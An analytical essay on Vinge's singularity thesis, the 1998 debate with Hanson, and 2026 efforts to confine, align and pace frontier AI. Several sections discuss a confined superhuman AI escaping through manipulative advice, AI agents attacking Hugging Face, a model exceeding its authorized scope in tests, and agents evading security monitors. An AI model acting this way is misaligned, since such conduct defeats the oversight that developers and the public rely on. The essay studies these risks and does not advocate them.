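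We can therefore forecast the result without forecasting each step, if we know what a player is trying to do and how good it is at doing it. For this reason, *Vingean uncertainty* rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

### What chess leaves out

Chess is an unusually favourable case. It has fixed rules and three possible results, and everyone knows what both players are trying to achieve.

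Greater intelligence produces no surprises in a simple enough game. For example, a superhuman mind plays noughts and crosses no better than a child who has learned to force a draw, but few of the things people care about are that simple.

We can still predict some of what a superhuman mind would do when we don't know its goal, though less than if we did. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding a giant alien machine. They might not know what it was for, but they could recognize metal pipes and superconducting cables, and conclude that someone very capable had wanted to move power efficiently. Almost any large project needs energy, so we could expect superhuman minds to want energy even before we knew what they wanted it for.

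The harder problem is that nobody minds how the winner wins in chess, whereas most of what matters to people in the real world is how a goal is achieved. Suppose that people ask a superhuman machine to end malaria, and they have good reason to think it will succeed. They can predict that malaria will end, but not whether the machine will use a vaccine, alter the mosquitoes or drain every marsh in Africa. Anyone who lives beside a marsh will care a great deal which method it chooses.

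We may also be wrong about the goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. Developers who train an AI system can test how it behaves, but they can't be sure what it would aim for once it was more powerful, so they can't predict even the result.

### The debate of September 1998

Vinge defended the claim in public in 1998. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings about the singularity, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Vinge answered them, and then anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians email list, which was popular with enthusiasts for radical technology. The open discussion ran from September 6 to 20, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

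#### Insects and goldfish

The programmer Hal Finney asked on the list whether "posthumans" would be understandable, and his answer appears in a selection of the posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). People often argued that we couldn't understand superhuman minds because they would be to us as we are to insects. Finney pointed out that insects get by quite well. A butterfly's instincts amount to a crude model of the world in which humans are large animals to avoid, and the model works because some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches thrive around us. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

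This is a good reply to the claim that we could know nothing, but it's less comforting than it sounds, because the butterfly's model covers only kinds of danger that butterflies have met before. It leaves out pesticides and a council's decision to turn a meadow into a car park, and these kill far more butterflies than nets do.

Vinge had compared people in a superhuman world to goldfish. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish can't think abstractly at all. He argued that a creature with a human level of understanding could grasp higher minds at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly.

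He also thought that economic history still applied. Progress had sped up greatly over most of the last hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster. Computers had become enormously faster over the last century, but the rate of progress had not increased much. He saw no simple link between fast processors and fast growth, so he wanted a better argument for the explosion that Vinge described. Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing forward while others hung back. Hanson answered that growth had long been like that, with always more ideas than people could put into practice.

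Hanson's evidence counts against a simple law that faster thinking means faster progress. But humans ran the economy in every period he cited, and people disagree about whether the old patterns would continue when that changed.

#### Vinge's retreat

Vinge admitted in his written replies that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's point about goldfish. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he had come to find a more moderate view increasingly plausible. He imagined a being whose conscious part was hardly deeper than a person's, but whose vast unconscious sorted and combined information. Such a being would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which is fairly easy to imagine.

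He was prepared to defend the claims that superhuman intelligence would plausibly be possible after a few more years of progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He repeated this milder position in 2005. He also explained that he used "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". This falls well short of an opaque wall, because it still allows the future to be described.

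Exasperated, Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" on the list and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did. Hanson had a point, since hardly anyone would deny that milder claim. The strong claim, that the future becomes unpredictable, would be remarkable if true, but Vinge couldn't support it, and the chess example counts against it.

Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that stopped clever people from thinking about the world after the singularity, and that some of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the transition were slow, speculating would be "a matter of life and death". Nick Bostrom, who also commented, thought that people who really believed nothing could be known would have no reason to try to make the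 singularity go well, because they couldn't tell which actions would help.

#### A horizon that moves

Another participant, Michael Lorrey, argued that the singularity would always lie in the future. As people enhanced their own intelligence, they would also see further ahead, so the limit of prediction would keep receding like a horizon.

Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would experience the change as a horizon, but he preferred the word "singularity" for two reasons. He expected the change to be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. He also doubted that the same person would exist afterward. An embryo develops into a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo has merely improved its view. The limit on prediction therefore depends on who is making the forecast, and Vinge's claim is about people who remain as they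 are.

Yudkowsky instead asked Hanson whether he would accept that the world would be unrecognizable to us in a million or a billion years. If so, they disagreed only about when. He thought that once technology could improve intelligence, human history would no longer be a guide to the speed of progress. This is a fair challenge, but it makes unknowability depend on the case for a runaway. Most people would agree that they can't picture the world in a million years, with or without superhuman minds.

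He also wrote a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which each expert sees the singularity in terms of his own field. Vinge, the mathematician, sees models break down, while Hanson, the economist, sees one more revolution at "a rapid but knowable pace".

Hanson kept to his approach in an article on the economics of the singularity for IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report on the subject. In the published version he expected a social upheaval more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he wrote on his blog that this was a bit too bold and that his last draft had been more modest. Vinge praised the article's "spectacular insights" but added that "weirdness necessarily leaks into" its later part.

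### What Vinge predicted anyway

Vinge speculated at length about what lay beyond the singularity, even though he believed it was an opaque wall. He expected minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, communicate far faster than speech, and grow or shrink to suit the problem they were working on. In 1998 he ranked a very sudden takeoff across a network of many small processors as the most likely scenario. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He admitted that he had no business speculating and that his scenarios, taken together, weren't consistent.

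These predictions conflict with Vinge's 1995 phrase "completely unknowable", but they fit the milder claim. Vinge inferred what such minds would be able to do from what they would be made of, since people can already copy software and a cable can carry far more than a voice. He didn't say what the minds would choose to do with these abilities. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of chess can tell which moves are possible without knowing which one a player will choose.

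Vinge's predictions also give a reason why our models might fail, which the comparison with goldfish doesn't. He thought the later world would be too different for our ideas of good and evil to apply, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that exchange little information. Many of our other models assume the same thing. If a mind could split into a thousand the day before an election and merge again afterwards, nobody would know how many votes it should have. Contracts and prison sentences would be just as hard to apply.

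But companies already behave like this, and people deal with them. Damien Sullivan observed in the 1998 debate that companies in Silicon Valley merge, split and dissolve all the time, and that together companies make things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. Economists and lawyers can still say useful things about companies. Minds that merge would make many of our models obsolete, but people might still be able to build new ones.

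### Forecasts of life afterwards

Several forecasters describe the world after the singularity in far more detail than Vinge did. To do so, each has to assume that something important stays the same.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2045 can hold only if the trend in computing continues unchanged after machines have surpassed people, and if minds with a million times our capacity still want roughly what people want now.

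Altman's prediction that people will still love their families and swim in lakes looks safer, because it is about people rather than superhuman minds. People have loved their families through every technological revolution so far. The prediction about lakes, however, assumes that humans will still control the land and water.

#### The $44 trillion scenario

In Bangkok, Clark described an "extreme" scenario by Anthropic's economists in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, 2026). *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026), which relays a Reuters story, quotes him admitting that the figure "sounds very outlandish". He said it assumed the technology would keep getting better, and he didn't present it as what would happen by default.

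Both outlets call the increase nearly 50 per cent, but from the figures given it is 43 per cent, or about 9.4 per cent a year for four years. Neither mentions inflation. If the $44 trillion includes it, ordinary growth accounts for a good part of the rise. Growth in the United States is normally roughly 4.5 per cent a year with inflation included, and at that rate output would reach about $36.7 trillion over the same period.

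Growth above 9 per cent would astonish American economists, but China's economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for about three decades after 1978 without anyone having to discard their models of the world. China did this largely by adopting existing technology, whereas Clark acknowledged that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions. The scenario includes an estimate of their total value but does not specify what they are.

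Any dollar figure for 2030 assumes that people and companies will still own things and sell them to one another, that prices can be compared with those of 2026, and that buyers will still want what the new machines produce. These assumptions are reasonable for four years in which humans stay in charge, but the economists would have no grounds for them otherwise.

Economic output is also a poor measure of what Vinge had in mind. Sullivan imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national product. Measured output might even fall at first if a machine cured a common disease and gave the cure away, because hospitals would lose income.

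### Failing to keep up

Clark told the same audience that faster progress would feel "confusing and disorienting". Many people who say the singularity has begun describe something similar, a world that changes faster than they can follow. This differs from a world that nobody could predict, because people would be able to keep up if they had more time or help.

Vinge's imaginary prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the guards, is a case of the first kind. A guard would need about 114 years to follow one hour of the prisoner's reasoning, but nothing in it is beyond human understanding, and a large team could finish sooner. This may not help in practice, because a finance minister who has to decide by Friday can't wait for a century of study.

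Vinge's strong claim would require a gap in understanding that more time couldn't close. Failed forecasts alone don't show that such a gap exists, because people have always been bad at forecasting. Hardly anyone in 1900 foresaw the world of 2000, even though humans made all the decisions in between. It would be better evidence, and much closer to the goldfish comparison, if machines explained at any length what they had done and the best human specialists still couldn't use the explanation to understand the next step.

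Nothing on record by late 2026 resembled the unpredictability Vinge described. Chess players had faced superhuman computers for almost thirty years and still couldn't beat them, but they could often explain a computer's move after seeing it. The mathematicians who faced OpenAI's 722 papers expected slow work, but they expected to understand the proofs eventually.

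## Whether the change can be controlled or stopped

In his 1993 essay, subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", Vinge asked whether people could avoid the singularity or at least guide it. He was mostly pessimistic. He thought that nobody could confine a superhuman machine for long, that rules strict enough to make it safe would make it less able than its rivals, that it would not be humanity's tool, and that competition would defeat any ban. Most of these claims can't be tested until such machines exist, but the one about competition concerns people and governments, whose behavior in 2026 provided a good deal of evidence.

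### Confinement

Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming soon and threatened the human status quo, but argued that people could confine such a machine with physical barriers or rules, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge described this as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

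Vinge compares a confined machine to a prisoner who thinks much faster than his captors and could compose "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Using the machine at all is therefore dangerous. People could ignore all its advice, but then they would have no reason to keep it running.

Drexler's scheme depends on how well people can check the machine's results. They can check a mathematical proof line by line without knowing how the machine found it, so a confined machine might be quite safe to use for mathematics. They would have much more trouble checking a plan to reform the banking system, because the plan's flaws might not show for years.

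Vinge also assumed that all the guards would think at human speed, but developers can use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. AI guards could keep up with the confined AI, but people would then have to be sure they could trust the guards, which is the same problem they had with the confined AI.

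Experts disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows a loss of control or only poor security. Crowcroft told Live Science that incompetence on both sides was to blame, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. Both may be right. The agents weren't superhuman, so the incident is weak evidence about Vinge's prisoner, but it does show that confinement depends on people who make ordinary mistakes.

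OpenAI later had teams of AI agents test its defences. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. More reassuringly, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. In practice, Drexler's approach probably means building imperfect barriers and trying to find their flaws before the AI does, which people would usually fail to do against a mind far faster than their own.

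### Rules

The other way to restrain a machine is to build rules into its mind, like the laws that forbid robots to harm people in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Vinge called this a wonderful dream, in which a willing slave with a thousand times your abilities could grant your every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. But he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would therefore favour the dangerous version.

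AI developers in 2026 put much of their effort into alignment, which means training a system so that its goals and behaviour match what people intend. Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages the model to think of itself as an ethical and thoughtful person. Amodei, quoted in Fortune, compared it to a letter from a dead parent that a child opens on reaching adulthood. Such a parent can't enforce anything and has to rely on the child's character.

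If alignment works, Vinge's trade-off mostly disappears, because a machine whose goals don't include doing harm loses little when a rule forbids harm. Altman told Fortune that he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved the problem because their model is "a nice guy". He also asked whose values a model should follow when people disagree, which better training can't settle.

Amodei disputes that competition has to favour dangerous machines, and calls his strategy a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers can have a similar effect, since most of them want software that does only what they asked. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI in September shelved the planned October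 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

This works only while safety also makes a product better. Requiring a person to approve every step of AI research would make the research safer but much slower, and no customer would pay extra for it. Before it listed its shares, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches.

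### A tool or a successor

Vinge answered Good's hope for a docile machine by comparing people with rabbits, but rabbits didn't design humans. If they had, they would presumably have made us care about them. The builders of the first superhuman machine will have at least some influence over its goals. If machines design its successors, the builders will have less influence over those, and Vinge's comparison will become more accurate with each generation.

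AI executives were arguing about much the same thing in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) made the dispute public. According to a summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei believed that humans would and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic disputed this account. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints part of Amodei's reply, in which he called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He applied the old argument against autocrats, that legitimacy matters more than efficiency. He did not object to AI doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

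Amodei had sounded different in late 2024, when he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He could say he was predicting this, not recommending it.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was among those who objected to any "handover" of society. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him as finding it hard to imagine humanity staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. That is Vinge's doubt exactly. Wang concludes from it that researchers have to leave the "default path" before such a machine exists. Altman said that losing "all agency and control" would be a terrible sales pitch, even in return for a cure for cancer. That is a reason to want control, but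 it doesn't explain how to keep it. (He and Musk have suggested merging with the machines.)

In Vinge's singularity, machines could take over driving progress while elected politicians kept every legal power they have now. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing jobs may therefore be hard to maintain when one of the jobs is AI research. He seems to see the difficulty, since he said during the same dispute that Anthropic didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously.

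### What Vinge feared

Vinge thought the world after humans could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, but he thought it might not be the scariest, and he drew an analogy with how people treat animals. A world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of small jobs for machines of about human intelligence, inside devices or in the lower workings of larger minds. Some of these machines might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. They might be the closest thing left to humans.

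Vinge found a little hope in a rule he remembered from Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it's hard to say what a superior mind would gain by being kind. In a runaway, each mind might have a reason to be kind, since it would soon have superiors too. But its kindness would help it only if its successors followed the same rule.

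Some people in the AI industry still fear extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Musk has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave people "like pet Labradors", a milder version of Vinge's comparison of humans to animals.

Altman expects the result to be hugely positive. But in "The Gentle Singularity", he proposes solving the alignment problem first and only then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. His optimism therefore depends on work that he doesn't consider finished.

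### "Someone else will get them first"

Vinge's broadest claim was that the singularity will happen if it can. He thought that laws against machines made in the likeness of the human mind, like those in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, would fail even if every government were in deadly fear of the machines. He argued that all advances in automation bring such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

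On this argument, the singularity could happen even if no one wants it. Two companies might both prefer that neither builds a dangerous machine, yet each might build one because it can't trust the other to hold back.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei had written in January that the trillions of dollars at stake were the "trap", according to Quartz.

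Governments were no more willing to hold back. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". VOA reports that Trump has also said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he told a summit in November that people had to watch it and be careful.

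#### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, which linked to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asked companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that safety work was falling behind. He proposed three steps:

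1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that someone can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

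Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop the self-improvement loop, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

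By December the evaluators had made the most progress. Anthropic had begun working with them, and the voluntary accord leading companies signed at the White House in September recommended similar steps. However, thezvi complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies weren't giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

The limits on speed were still proposals. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the legislation Amodei called for on November 30. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a leading model, not only when they release it. They would also have to accept outside audits and embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Officials could stop a company from training or releasing a model that fell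 short of safety standards for its level of ability.

The United States and China have started talking about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they had agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The name "super intelligence" overstates the scope of the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that it is Trump's term for AI, and the Chinese statement calls the talks an AI dialogue.

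Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither government put the military agreement into a written statement after the talks. Before the meeting, Bessent had also spoken of the two countries sharing good testing practices and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These aims are useful, but none of them would slow AI development.

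Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei supports such restrictions as part of his plan to slow AI development, because he doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies.

#### The pauses

Companies also held some work back without waiting for a law. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first of OpenAI's pauses in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. The main decisions were:

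| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

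Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case because no accident forced it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The February policy accepts close rivals as a reason not to delay, and Anthropic's rivals were close, but it waited anyway. This is evidence against the view that nobody would ever give up ground to a competitor.

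The sacrifice may be smaller than it sounds. The blog Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October. The blog's author believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic also released new models in September and November, and its smaller research projects continued.

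Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later ones more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought this absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the six waits would total 12 weeks.

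Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period he wants the law to require comes closer to that, since six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because older models could keep doing research during each wait.

On this evidence, Vinge was largely right about bans and a little too pessimistic about restraint. Companies accepted delays of weeks in a race they measure in months, but no leading company or government dropped out. An agreement that lasted for years while one side could have gained by breaking it would be better evidence against him.

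### Speed as a choice

Vinge called the singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and what technology makes possible. But he thought people could make it less harmful by setting the initial conditions. "We are the initiators", he wrote, comparing the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger however large it is. He added that it might not be clear how best to guide it.

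Amodei puts much more weight on this freedom. He thinks the chance of disaster from AI depends on what builders and governments choose to do, so he rejects the view that it is fixed, like the odds of a dice roll. He also answers Vinge's doubt about the right nudge. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he saw no good use for the time, because he thought studying alignment in the models of that period was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are capable enough to show developers what can go wrong.

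Amodei agrees with Vinge about more than his title suggests. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Vinge made the same argument against bans, though without naming the rival. In reply, thezvi asked whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. An answer would show whether he objects to a pause itself or only thinks it cannot be arranged.

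Some critics say slowing down isn't enough. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Clark took a middle position in Bangkok. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"* reports that he said AI was still under human control but that only a few years remained to put proper safeguards in place.

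The same difference appears in how forecasters state their dates. AI 2027 has an ending in which people slow the race down, and the AI Futures Project's November forecast assumed nobody would deliberately do so. Vinge made an exception for wars and other disasters but not for a decision to stop, because he didn't believe anyone could enforce one.

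## Which predicted dates have failed and which are open

Forecasters have been predicting dates for superhuman machines since at least 1959. No such machine had clearly appeared by December 2026, so every predicted date before then had failed. Several of the best-known dates, including Vinge's, were still open.

Good's dates in the table come from Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original texts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The dates for Moravec, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Son come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that quotes old forecasts and labels some of them false. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, and Masayoshi Son runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

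| Forecaster | Said in | Date predicted | Event | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | Intelligence explosion | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | By 2000 | Superhuman AI | Failed |
| Good | 1970 | 1984 to 2004 | Superhuman AI | Failed |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | About 2036 | Superhuman AI | Open |
| Moravec | 1988 | About 2010 | Human-level AI | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Superhuman intelligence | Open |
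| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Singularity | Failed |
| Bostrom | 1998 | By 2033 | Superhuman AI | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | By 2029 | Human-level AI | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2005 to 2020 | Runaway self-improvement | Failed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | Singularity, in his sense | Open |
| Goertzel | 2006 | About 2016, with enough effort | Singularity | Failed |
| Son | 2017 | By 2047 | Singularity | Open |
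| Goertzel | 2024 | 2027 to 2032 | Human-level AI | Open |
| Musk | April 2024 | End of 2025 | AI smarter than any one human | Failed |
| Altman | 2024 | "A few thousand days", so the early 2030s | Superhuman AI | Open |
| Musk | August 2026 | End of 2027 | Superhuman AI at anything digital | Open |

The failed predictions are less damning than they look, because superhuman AI can arrive only once, if at all, and every date that passes before then must be wrong. Everyone who predicted a crewed Moon landing by the end of 1968 was wrong, but the first one came just seven months later. The table does show that people using quite different methods all named dates that were too early.

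Good pushed his central estimate about fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978 and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

Moravec extrapolated the power of computers. According to the archive's assessment, the hardware arrived on time, but the abilities he expected from it did not. Vinge later considered this failure the best argument against his own forecast.

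In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, imagined an AI whose speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The archive gives 2021 as his predicted date, although the passage it quotes contains no date. In 2001 he guessed that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". He has since disowned these writings, asking readers on his website to treat anything he wrote up to 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name.

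Lists of failed predictions need checking too. Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that the technological *means* to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The archive lists him as wrong because superhuman intelligence itself did not exist by 2023, but nobody can be sure the means didn't exist until someone builds such a mind and we can see what it required. His window for superhuman intelligence itself runs to the end of 2030. The archive also includes a 1970 quotation in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, promised that a machine would match the average person within eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser doubts the quotation because he found so many mistakes in the magazine article it came from, including Alan Turing's first name given as "Ronald".

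### Two equations that reach infinity

The oldest forecast in the table that is still open came from Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of how machines can learn from data. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Hardware with the computing power of one human brain costs about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match all the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion.
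2. The price halves every four years. After forty years, in 2025, the ten thousand machines cost only $100 million.
3. The machines then do computer science themselves, so the price starts to fall faster.
4. If people spend $10 million a year on more of them, the number of machines becomes infinite after about eleven more years, in 2036.

Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Solomonoff's equation is

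dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

where A is 0.173, which corresponds to a price that halves every four years, and R is the yearly spending as a share of what it would cost to duplicate the whole community at the starting price. Because of the c², a community twice as large eventually grows about four times as fast, and that is what produces an infinity.

He didn't believe in the infinity, writing that such a result usually means the equations are no longer valid, but he thought hundredfold growth in those eleven years was very likely. AI companies in 2025 spent thousands of times his spending figure. But his calculation also assumed that people would know how to program the machines, and he thought the theory this required could take 1 to 50 years to develop. In a note, the essay's transcriber uses his research milestones instead of his prices and gives a range of 2022 to 2076.

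Von Foerster's equation for world population, N = K / (T − t), has the same feature. It means that

dN/dt = N²/K

so that each doubling of the population also doubles its percentage growth rate. There is a sensible story behind this. More people make more inventions, the inventions feed more people, and those people invent more in turn. The equation fitted the historical estimates well, but its date for infinity, Friday, November 13, 2026, passed uneventfully.

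The prediction failed because parents chose to have fewer children as countries grew richer and more children survived. The world's population growth rate peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, but the equation required it to keep rising, to 10 per cent by 2016. In most of the world the move to smaller families had hardly begun by 1960, so even a better fit to the earlier data could not have revealed it.

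A good fit to past data therefore supports an equation only while the process that produced the data stays the same. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are especially vulnerable to this problem, because they predict that machines will replace the people whose work produced all the data. Progress could then be faster or slower than the old curve.

### Musk's changing dates

Elon Musk has given so many dates that it's easy to find two that conflict. The main ones are:

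- In 2022 he said that AGI would most likely be here by 2029, according to Wadhwa and Marcus, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.
- In 2023 he put superintelligence five or six years away, so in 2028 or 2029, as Entrepreneur (2024) recalled.
- In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported.
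- In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. The remark is in LatestLY's *Elon Musk Forecasts AI Will Be Smarter Than All of Humanity Collectively* (2026).
- On August 31, 2026 he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", by which he meant any task that doesn't involve "shaping atoms".
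- In September 2026 he said AI could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

Musk's April 2024 guess failed on any ordinary reading. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025, still failed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. In the same interview, Musk defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and said it would arrive "probably next year, within two years", according to BusinessLIVE (2024). That prediction had also failed by its later deadline, April 2026.

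*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares Musk's statements of April 2024 and August 2026 and concludes that he had quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. But the two statements make different claims. The later one leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to fulfil, though the earlier claim was about intelligence and probably never required physical skills. In another way the later claim is much harder to fulfil, because it covers *anything* digital. An AI could be smarter than any one human overall and still be bad at editing videos, so someone could consistently have expected the first by 2025 and the second by 2027. Musk also made the later statement in a narrower context, replying to a software executive in a conversation about AI agents and hacking (Raj, 2026, *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*).

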